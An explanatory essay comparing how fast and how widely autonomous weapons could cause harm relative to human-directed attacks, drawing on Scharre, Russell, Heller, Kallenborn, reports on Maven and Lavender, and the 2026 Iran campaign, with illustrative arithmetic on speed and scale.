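# Speed and Scale of Harm from Autonomous Weapons Compared with Human-Directed Attacks

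## What an autonomous weapon is and what is claimed about its harm

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and destroy radars. More recent reports, some of them disputed, describe autonomous weapons attacking convoys and retreating troops. Many writers argue that these weapons could do harm far faster and more widely than people who direct each attack, and that an error could spread before anyone regained control. Others think the weapons could in time behave better than soldiers. Both views compare these weapons with human-directed attacks, in which a person chooses or approves each target, even if machines help carry out the attack.

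Governments and humanitarian bodies define an autonomous weapon by what it does rather than by its size, shape or intelligence. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets policy for the American armed forces, applies the term to any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Even so, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the term has no settled meaning in practice. People use it sometimes for what a weapon is technically able to do and sometimes for what its owners allow it to do.

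### Authority to kill, written in advance

A machine can only select targets by a rule. This rule, usually called a target profile, is the sensor pattern and conditions, fixed in advance, that lead the weapon to attack. The British disarmament group Article 36 proposed the idea in *Target profiles* (2020) as a building block for defining autonomous weapons, because the weapons vary greatly in physical form but use the same internal process. The sensor may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. The profile may be the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the example of a profile based on the way a person moves.

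The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, shows the sequence. It is a loitering munition, a single-use flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. Before launch, people decide which radar emissions count as a target, and where and for how long the weapon will search. A matching signal then triggers the dive. The people who launched the weapon may not know which radar set it off, or exactly where and when the strike happened.

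Giving a machine authority to kill in code roughly means that people program in a target pattern, an area and a time, but not their reasons for choosing them. If a reason lapses, for example because a radar's crew has surrendered, the weapon will still attack a signal that fits the profile, unless somebody foresaw the case and wrote a condition for it. Paul Scharre (2016) calls this brittleness in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Such systems do exactly what they are programmed to do, so they are reliable in the conditions their designers had in mind and unreliable outside them.

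The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that a machine decides nothing. It executes targeting rules, so a human has decided to kill whenever it fires. The ICRC, which wants new treaty limits on the weapons, agrees that the decision to attack is always a person's. It concludes that a commander must judge, before activation, the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its use. Critics and defenders still disagree about how well anyone can do that for situations they have not yet seen.

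### Three kinds of human control

Scharre sorts autonomous systems by what a person can do while the machine is working. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew firing an American HARM missile, for example, chooses a particular radar, and the missile steers itself onto it. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Warships use the Phalanx gun this way because incoming missiles leave little time for a sailor to approve each burst. With a human out of the loop, as with the Harpy, a person can neither approve an attack nor stop it in time. Harpy destroys radars, as HARM does, but nobody picks out the particular radar for it. HARM therefore carries out human-directed attacks, while Phalanx and Harpy are both autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction and counts supervised weapons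 as autonomous.

Some cases are harder to classify. A supervisor may have the right to intervene but no practical chance to, which Scharre compares to handing a passenger the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic. Approval can also cover more than one target. American policy lets an operator choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and still counts the weapon as semi-autonomous, its term for a human in the loop. The directive excludes general classes of target, such as any tank of a given model, but it leaves open a case described in Just Security. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones should then hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation. If they do, it is hard to say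 that a person chose those targets.

The same aircraft can also switch between kinds of human control. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can run a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop without any change to the drone.

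### Weapons without AI, and software without weapons

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The target profile of an anti-personnel mine can be as simple as a weight on a plate, and nobody supervises the mine after laying it. The ICRC therefore treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, although the Department of Defense leaves them out of its directive. Scharre makes the general point that a weapon's complexity does not determine how much control humans have over it, since even a very sophisticated weapon can wait for permission at every step.

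In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, quadcopter drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. Their onboard software could adjust the flight path if they lost the radio link, and it could identify and rank targets. Operators still selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones therefore fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, as do programs that recommend targets to a commander, provided that a person makes the choice.

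AI lets people write target profiles that no simple sensor could apply, but it also makes it harder to foresee what will match them. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks, which generally did about as well as people, labelled patterns resembling static as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Someone who had seen only the networks' good performance would have little reason to expect these errors.

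Software agents are also distinct from autonomous weapons. A software agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions on computers, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a network. It may do serious damage, but it targets files, accounts and machines and does not fire anything. The Department of Defense excludes cyberspace capabilities from its directive, and Just Security finds it unclear where military planning agents would fit. Evidence about agents applies only partly to weapons, because it helps show how quickly a program can work through many targets and how copies of one program behave together, but is much less informative about fuel, range, ammunition or the difficulty of recognising a tank under a tree.

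### Autonomous weapons in use

Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, apart from a few such as the Harpy, but that is now out of date. The ICRC reports that most of those in service still attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where no civilians are present, and that almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Other cases are less settled. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can find and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones engaging convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Heller lists the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher among weapons with a fully autonomous mode, but acknowledges that nobody has established whether either side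 used that mode. The Pentagon told Bloomberg in June 2026 that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says future war may require completely autonomous systems.

The Turkish broadcaster A News noted in November 2026, as governments extended their treaty talks for two more years, that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a given attack. This is because whether a person approved a strike often depends on settings and orders, and a drone's wreckage looks the same either way. Manufacturers also have an interest in describing their weapons in whatever way wins contracts.

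### Four claims about harm

The argument that autonomous weapons would do more harm than people directing each attack combines four claims: that attacks come faster, that one person can attack more targets, that errors repeat, and that stopping is harder. Writers tend to treat these as a single claim, but they need different evidence, and one can be true where another is false. Mines, for example, operate without supervision and have done enormous harm, but not through speed, since a mine can lie in place for years and explodes only once.

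The claim about speed has supporters on both sides of the debate. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, warns that weapons operating at such speed and scale could accidentally escalate a conflict. In its doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, and presents this as an advantage. Neither source shows how much of that time a human spends choosing the target, the only step that an autonomous weapon removes by definition.

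The claim about numbers is most closely associated with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long argued that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. According to the campaign page, an army that buys twice as many guns also needs twice as many soldiers to fire them. The harm from autonomous weapons would depend only on the size of the arsenal, so one person could in theory activate a swarm of hundreds or thousands. Because this is an argument about labour, a fair test has to consider what else limits an attack and how many targets one person can already strike with a battery of missiles.

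Scharre is the main source for the other two claims. A soldier who misjudges a target has made one mistake, whereas a software flaw is likely to be present in every weapon of that type. He imagines a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and then a force in which many weapons do so at once. He also argues that a person who must approve each attack acts as a natural fail-safe, because the next attack cannot happen until that person has had a chance to notice the last one. Removing that person raises the damage potential, which is the harm a failing system could do before anyone can correct it. Scharre adds that a human in the loop will not necessarily prevent the first wrong attack, and that the fail-safe works only if the operator has enough information to judge each attack rather than approve it automatically.

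Humanitarian organisations make an overlapping case with a different emphasis. The ICRC wants limits on the duration, scale and area of each use, and supervision that allows timely intervention. It therefore treats the scale of attacks and the difficulty of stopping them as real problems. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, put more weight on unlawful killing, indiscriminate attacks and the erosion of accountability, which would remain concerns even if autonomous weapons were no faster than people.

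### The case that machines could do better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued for many years that human conduct in war sets a low standard for robots to meet. Soldiers shoot out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin called a ban on autonomous weapons premature in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* (2015).

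Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and reliably acts on that reasoning. Decades of psychological research, he says, show that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. Cognitive biases, physical limits, stress and prejudice all distort the decision to fire. He thinks compassion prevents little harm compared with what anger and stress cause. Because sensors and AI are improving quickly, he thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. The objection he finds most persuasive is that democracies may go to war more easily if machines reduce casualties.

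The research Heller draws on is strong evidence that people perform poorly, but his comparison also relies on a forecast of how machines will perform. The ICRC doubts that forecast particularly for attacks on people, because someone can surrender, be wounded or stop fighting between activation and strike, and human behaviour varies too much for a profile written beforehand to capture. The forecast seems more reliable for radars and warships, which remain military targets whatever their crews are doing.

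Scharre's worry remains even if Heller and Arkin are right, because they are discussing the typical attack and he is discussing failure. He himself expects machines to outperform people under normal conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers get 20 of every 1,000 attacks wrong, for unrelated reasons, and that a type of autonomous weapon makes no ordinary errors but has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that makes all 1,000 attacks wrong. The machines would average 10 wrong attacks, half the soldiers' 20, but their bad case would be 1,000. If someone could halt the faulty weapons after 50 attacks, the machines' average would fall to 0.5 and their bad case to 50.

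## Which steps of an attack automation makes faster

How quickly attacks follow one another partly determines whether someone could halt a faulty type of weapon after 50 attacks, before it made all 1,000. An autonomous weapon saves the time a person would have spent choosing each target, which can be nearly the whole length of an attack or only a few seconds of an hour-long one.

An attack has roughly seven steps. People or machines find a possible target, identify it, decide whether and how to attack it, approve the attack, fire, wait while the weapon travels, and assess the damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes nearly the same sequence in its study of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

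### Where the time goes

Finding targets used to take a long time because sensors record far more than people can watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, some American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images. Analysts also had to gather material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, recalled that 97% of the time went on gathering the data and 3% on analysing it.

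The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that came out of that programme, puts all these feeds on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which covers the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI could finish in seconds some work that had once taken "hours and sometimes even days". Taken literally, that is a gain of a thousandfold or more, but he was talking about sifting data. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not say which AI systems he meant.

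Identification is harder to speed up, since an analyst still has to confirm the software's labels and someone has to check that the target is lawful. Deciding how to attack has become much quicker. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Maven does this in one system and ranks the available aircraft or launchers by measures such as distance and time to strike. The request then goes up the chain of command, and how long approval takes depends on the officer.

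Firing takes moments once an armed aircraft or loaded launcher is in position, but getting it there can take days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for other military work that AI could speed up and found that American staffs still plan daily air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour timeline. The main obstacle to using AI was access to data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep for themselves.

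Software does little to shorten a weapon's flight to its target. A cruise missile that flies at 900 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres whether a person or a program chose the target, although a program might save some of that time by picking a closer launcher. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy are an exception because they make most of the journey before they find a target, and the final dive may last only seconds.

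Assessing the damage can take weeks. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* cites an Israeli army report that 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day of the war that began in February 2026. In April the army's own summary, *Operation Roaring Lion* (IDF, 2026), put the share at 60%. Iran may have repaired some launchers, or the army may have recounted. Either way, finding out what the attacks had achieved took far longer than carrying them out.

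### Missile defence, where people were too slow

Armed forces first stopped approving each target in cases where a human decision would have come too late, as with the Phalanx gun on warships. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have had air defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Their software is simple by present standards. ARI, an American advocacy group for AI regulation, says that Aegis and Patriot, the main American air defence systems at sea and on land, run on if-then rules that engineers can trace afterwards.

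Crews need the automatic mode because they may have too little time to approve each shot. If a ship's radar first picks up a low-flying missile 20 kilometres away, the missile arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 20 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. The ship has to fire well before then, and several missiles may come at once from different directions. An officer who needed 20 seconds to approve each shot could deal with two or three of the slower missiles and none of the faster ones.

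This argument does not easily apply to attacks on ground targets. An object closing on a warship at that speed is very probably hostile and leaves no time to check, whereas a fixed target such as an ammunition depot usually does. Although the automatic modes are old, Scharre says that crews have not used them widely in war, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

ARI has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. Five seconds would add less than 1% to an attack that takes 20 minutes, so the delay would usually be a small military disadvantage. The benefit could also be small, since one Israeli intelligence source who reported spending 20 seconds on each target described that check as a "rubber stamp".

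### Gospel and Lavender

That source spoke to +972, the magazine that disclosed two Israeli systems for selecting targets in Gaza. Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, because an officer still had to approve the targets.

According to +972's account, summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. Unnamed intelligence officers said the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants, but that they spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. Fortune could not verify their claims.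 Common Dreams, also drawing on +972, adds that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had selected someone.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or a working week for five officers. If each name had taken an hour (an invented figure, for comparison), the same five would have needed more than three and a half years. The check would then be 180 times faster because the officers did less checking, under pressure from a list that only a machine could have made so long, and not because a machine sped up the check itself. If the 90% figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, and confirming that a name belonged to a man would have caught few of those errors.

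The Israeli army denies using AI to identify terrorists and rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It calls the systems tools for managing intelligence. The Conversation reports that the army also says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

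The army's description of its rules does little to refute the reports of reviews lasting under a minute, because officers can skip a step that such a rule requires. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, suggests why reviews might have been that short. Analysts were tired, under pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the evidence for the reported times is narrow, because most articles that repeat them rely on the same magazine and its anonymous sources. An exception is Middle East Eye, whose own Israeli intelligence source, cited in The Conversation, called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

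### The bombing of Iran in 2026

The numbers for the American and Israeli bombing of Iran are the armed forces' own claims, but they show how the pace changed from day to day.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models make targeting another five times faster. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports a much smaller comparison from Cooper, who called the campaign's opening nearly "double the scale" of the American assault on Iraq in 2003. If CSIS and Cooper are both comparing targets struck per day, their figures are hard to reconcile unless American capacity fell to about a fifth of its 2003 level before Maven arrived.

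The first day is a poor test of how fast anyone can select targets, because American forces were working through a list that Central Command had built up over a long time. The pace then dropped to about 350 targets a day on the second and third days and about 300 on the fourth. Fox News' *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* reported a running total of 1,700 after 72 hours, citing a Central Command fact sheet, and Terrill's (2026) *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* reported just over 2,000 after 96 hours. The pace picked up between the seventh and tenth days, once American aircraft could fly more freely over Iran and drop cheaper bombs, and then settled at 300 to 500 a day.

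Anews' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that the total passed 13,000 targets over 38 days, according to a September statement by the Air Force chief of staff. That is an average of about 340 a day. CSIS attributes the plateau to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop new targets once the original list runs out. American commanders probably also used long-range missiles sparingly, which cost around $3.5 million each. *Fury from the Skies*, a study by the French think tank Ifri, concludes that munitions stocks and production now govern campaigns of this kind. Developing targets involves human judgement, but neither CSIS nor Ifri lists final approval among the limits.

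Probasco's study helps explain why approval mattered so little. With Maven, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an American targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war, and worked at roughly the same speed. Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target, but no one has shown that they can do this in war. If they could, and accepted every target, they would finish a typical day's target list for Iran in about 20 minutes, but aircraft would need the rest of the day to attack the targets.

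Comparisons between armies also depend on what each one counts. The Israeli army reports about 10,800 strikes in Iran. The Jerusalem Post says these hit around 4,000 targets, since one target can be a whole base with several buildings. Counting strikes instead of targets makes the Israeli campaign look 2.7 times as fast. Ifri's total of some 24,000 targets in 40 days seems to add American targets to Israeli strikes.

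### How much faster the whole attack becomes

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each aircraft took longer than that to fly to Iran and bomb a target, but many attacks were under way at once. The number of attacks per hour is the number in progress divided by the hours each one takes. A hundred launchers whose attacks each last an hour make 100 attacks an hour, as do 34 launchers whose attacks each last 20.4 minutes. An army can therefore raise its rate by buying more launchers, without making any single attack quicker.

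Writers who claim that automation makes attacks "orders of magnitude faster" usually have the single attack in mind. Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that an attack takes 60 minutes. Forty of them go on deciding, which here covers everything from finding the target to approving the strike, and 20 go on the flight. If software makes the deciding 100 times faster, it takes 24 seconds, and the attack takes 20.4 minutes. The gain is about 3. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

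gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If deciding takes two thirds of an attack's time, automating it can make the whole attack at most three times as fast, even if decisions become instantaneous. If automation can make 59 minutes of a 60-minute attack a hundred times as fast, the attack takes 1.59 minutes, which is about 38 times as fast. Attacks by software on other computers may come close to this, because code needs almost no travel time.

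| Invented case | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike: 40 minutes of deciding become 100 times faster, 20 minutes of flight stay | 60 min | 20.4 min | 2.9 |
| Software attack: 59 minutes become 100 times faster, 1 minute stays | 60 min | 1.59 min | 38 |
| Missile strike already using AI: the last 24 seconds of human approval disappear | 20.4 min | 20 min | 1.02 |
| Loitering munition already overhead: 20 seconds of approval disappear, a 10-second dive stays | 30 s | 10 s | 3 |

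The hour-long attack could become 100 times faster only if the steps that automation doesn't speed up took no more than 36 seconds in total. Analysts face a similar limit. By Cukor's figures, they would work at most about 33 times faster if software gathered the data instantly and the remaining 3% of the work took as long as before.

The fairest human-directed attack to compare with an autonomous weapon is the missile strike that already uses AI. Most of the 40 minutes was spent on work that Maven can speed up while a person still chooses the target. Also removing that person shortens the attack by 2%. Comparing an autonomous weapon with a targeting staff from 2003 credits the weapon with gains that an army can get without it.

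Removing the person saves a larger share of the time when the weapon is already close to its target, as the loitering munition shows. Doing so also matters when the enemy jams the radio link, because approval may never arrive and a drone that needs it cannot attack. ARI considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also the situation with the highest risk of unintended attacks, because nobody can call the weapon back.

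Human approval can also limit the number of attacks while adding little time to each one. At 20 seconds per target, one officer can approve 180 attacks an hour. That officer could approve all the targets the United States attacked in Iran on an average day in under two hours, but would need more than five and a half hours to approve one target for each of 1,000 loitering munitions overhead.

### When speed saves lives

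People who favour automation reply that faster weapons also protect people, and missile defence is their best example. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first days of the 2026 war, and some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90% of the missiles and drones fired at them. Patriot batteries, which have an automatic mode, engaged missiles. The published rates do not separate automatic shots from those a crew approved, so they cannot show how many lives automation saved. The argument is still sound when waiting for approval means being hit and few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

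A fast attack can also destroy a launcher before it fires or moves. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that by 10 March, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. CSIS links the fall to strikes on launchers, stockpiles and factories, but adds that Iran's command may have broken down or that Iran may have been saving its remaining weapons. It is unknown how much of the fall was due to faster targeting. Speed could plausibly matter against a mobile launcher that is in the open for a few minutes, and much less against a factory.

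Doing one step faster can also leave people more time for another. In a Bloomberg report that Jewish World Review reprinted, Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said that AI screened data first so that analysts could concentrate on verification. In the missile strike illustration, a commander could spend ten of the minutes saved on extra checks and still finish the attack in about half the original time. Scharre makes a similar argument about missile attack warnings, which leave leaders only minutes to respond.

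This works only if commanders spend the time on checking. In Gaza, they spent it on producing a longer list of targets, if +972's sources are right. A commentary for RUSI similarly argues that the tempo of the Iran campaign had compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". It blames this for an American Tomahawk strike on a school on the first day. That explanation is plausible but uncertain. If the site was on Central Command's long-standing target list, staff had ample time to check it before the war, and the strike may have happened because nobody rechecked an old entry.

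Evidence that AI-assisted targeting has made attacks safer is also hard to find. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The number and type of strikes may also have changed, so the increase does not prove that the software was to blame, but it counts against assuming that faster targeting leads to more careful targeting.

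Commanders may also feel unable to use the extra time if they expect an enemy to act first. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors relied on machines that made bad but faster decisions. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) describes the "battlefield singularity", Chinese military academics' term for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that reaching this point might take several decades.

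## How many targets one person can attack

A pilot who steers attack drones by hand flies one at a time, whereas one person could release many autonomous weapons at once. How many more people an attacker could kill this way depends on what else limits the attack.

### Weapons that need no pilot

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, calls a weapon scalable if its owner can do more harm simply by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable because each one needs a soldier, and a million soldiers need "essentially a whole nation-state" behind them. He argues that just a few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons, and he expects this to shift power from states towards terrorists and criminal organisations.

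Russell also uses the argument against Arkin, who thinks robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Arkin's comparison assumes that the occasions for killing stay the same, which Russell likens to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. A robot that is more careful than a soldier in every attack could still kill more civilians if its owner launches a hundred times as many attacks.

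As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 pilots each fly one drone at a time for eight hours, and each sortie takes 30 minutes. Together they fly 1,600 sorties. If each pilot instead releases 50 autonomous drones every half hour, the total is 80,000, which would require 5,000 pilots flying one drone at a time. The supply of drones then becomes the limit. At an assumed $500 each, 80,000 drones would cost $40 million.

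Most of that gain comes from automating the flying, though, not the choice of target. Suppose the drones fly themselves but wait for a person to approve each target, and each approval takes 20 seconds, as one intelligence source reported from Gaza. Each of the 100 people then spends about 17 minutes of every half hour approving 50 targets, and the total is still 80,000.

| Invented case: 100 people, eight hours | Attacks | Main limit |
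|---|---|---|
| Each flies one drone at a time | 1,600 | Pilots |
| Each releases 50 self-flying drones per half hour and approves every target in 20 seconds | 80,000 | Drones, radio links |
| Each releases 50 autonomous drones per half hour | 80,000 | Drones |

At that pace, a person can barely check each target before approving it, and can keep up only if the radio links work and the requests arrive evenly. If all 50 drones found a target in the same minute, the last would wait more than 15 minutes for an answer, and many small drones would run out of battery before then.

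Removing the human operator makes much less difference against fixed targets. Cruise missiles and long-range drones already fly without a pilot to coordinates that a person entered beforehand, so a few crews can attack as many buildings as they have missiles for. Autonomous weapons make the most difference against targets whose positions nobody knows in advance, such as vehicles and people on foot.

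Someone also has to unpack, arm and set out the weapons. If that takes one person two minutes per drone (again an invented figure), 80,000 drones need about 330 people for the eight hours, more than three times the number of operators. Russell's few people could avoid this by preparing early, since 16 people could set up a million drones in a year of ordinary working hours, but they would then have to store and hide the armed drones.

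### Kallenborn's case that swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Russell's phrase "weapons of mass destruction" has legal consequences, because treaties bar such weapons from the seabed and from orbit without defining them. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, defines a swarm as drones that exchange information and change their behaviour in response. This excludes large numbers of drones that people coordinate or program in advance. In Kallenborn's view, only armed swarms that both move and choose targets by themselves qualify as weapons of mass destruction.

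American government bodies alone have used 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so Kallenborn instead compares swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those weapons can kill very large numbers of people. A swarm could too, because its owner can keep adding drones until it passes any threshold, and 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass nearly all of them. Those weapons also cannot spare civilians, since gas drifts and a nuclear blast is too large. Kallenborn judged in 2020 that autonomous drones could not reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a soldier from a farmer who owns a gun. Swarms kill with ordinary bullets and explosives instead of poison, disease or radiation, but he does not think this rules them out as weapons of mass destruction.

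Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, say there is a strong case for classing swarms of autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, and that swarms would be safer to transport and harder to detect than most other weapons of this kind.

The argument about thresholds is weaker than it looks, because 10,000 piloted bombers would pass the same thresholds. The only difference is that autonomous weapons need fewer people, so the argument reduces to Russell's. The argument about sparing civilians depends on image recognition, which has improved since 2020. It also concerns armies that want to spare civilians, since an attacker who wants to kill civilians gains little from better recognition of soldiers.

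Kallenborn's evidence that swarms can grow is also limited, because it comes from light shows, in which drones follow planned routes and don't have to find targets. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he pointed out that the chip company Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018.

Communication between drones makes an attack more efficient. If 80,000 drones each picked one of 80,000 people at random, without coordinating, they would attack about 63% of them (1 − 1/e), or some 50,600 people, because many drones would pick the same people. If the drones divided the targets perfectly, they could attack all 80,000. In this example, coordination therefore increases the number of people attacked by at most about 58%, far less than the fiftyfold gain from releasing drones in batches.

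Kallenborn expects swarms to be poor deterrents, because so many defences exist, and poor assassination weapons, because the victim would see them coming. He considers them most dangerous to infantry and crowds of civilians, who have little protection from air attack.

### How many people human-directed attacks have killed

People have killed on this scale without autonomous weapons. The figures below for Tokyo and Rwanda are approximate, and historians dispute them. The range for Hiroshima includes both the soldiers and the civilians in Kallenborn's estimate.

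| Event | Deaths | Duration | People who carried it out | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo raid, 9–10 March 1945 | 80,000 to 100,000 | Under three hours of bombing | About 3,000 aircrew | 279 bombers with incendiary bombs |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 90,000 to 146,000 | One explosion, with many deaths in later months | 12 crew on the bomber | One atomic bomb |
| Rwandan genocide, April to July 1994 | 500,000 to 800,000 | About 100 days | Roughly 175,000 to 210,000 | Machetes, clubs and guns |

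If half of the 80,000 drones in the illustration killed someone, 40,000 people would die in eight hours. That is several times the daily toll in Rwanda, but at most half the toll of one night in Tokyo. Airmen over Tokyo killed an average of about 30 people each, compared with two to five for each killer in Rwanda. Explosives and fire thus raised the number of deaths per attacker long before anyone could automate the choice of target.

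The aircrews depended on many other people. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 at its peak, and the bombers over Tokyo needed factories, island airfields and thousands of ground staff. No private group could have bought either capability. Drones also need factories, but civilian companies already make drones and sell them openly. Russell's claim about terrorists is therefore stronger than his claim about states, which have long been able to kill tens of thousands in a night. However, Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* concludes that swarms need a strong industrial base to sustain them, which weakens the claim about terrorists.

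All three attacks also needed the consent of the people who took part. The crews over Tokyo followed orders and could not see individual victims. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were building. Rwanda's organisers needed people to take part far more actively, face to face with their victims, and persuaded or coerced them within weeks through local officials, militias, radio broadcasts, threats and the promise of loot.

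Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that soldiers' consciences limit killing. According to Russell (2022), Human Rights Watch invited him to join its campaign in 2013 with a letter that called human compassion "an important check on the killing of civilians". The historical record supports this only modestly. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse his men from shooting the Jews of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at first, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day. At My Lai in 1968, soldiers had killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers before Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and other villagers and saved several of the villagers.

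Soldiers' refusals have had larger effects when rulers ordered attacks on their own people. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament. Russell thinks autonomous weapons suit repression because nobody can bribe them or move them with pleas for mercy. These few cases suggest that such weapons would be more useful to a ruler who distrusts the army than to a state that wants to bomb a foreign city. The cases may understate the effect of refusal, because a ruler who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order.

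### The Slaughterbots dispute

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Russell. In the film, tiny drones recognise faces, fly at people's heads and set off a small explosive charge. Terrorists obtain the drones and commit mass killings around the world. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views.

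Scharre responded within weeks in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In an excerpt published by his think tank, CNAS (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but, according to Mind Matters (2018), disputed four other assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. Still, he wrote in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2019) that autonomy can let one person control many systems.

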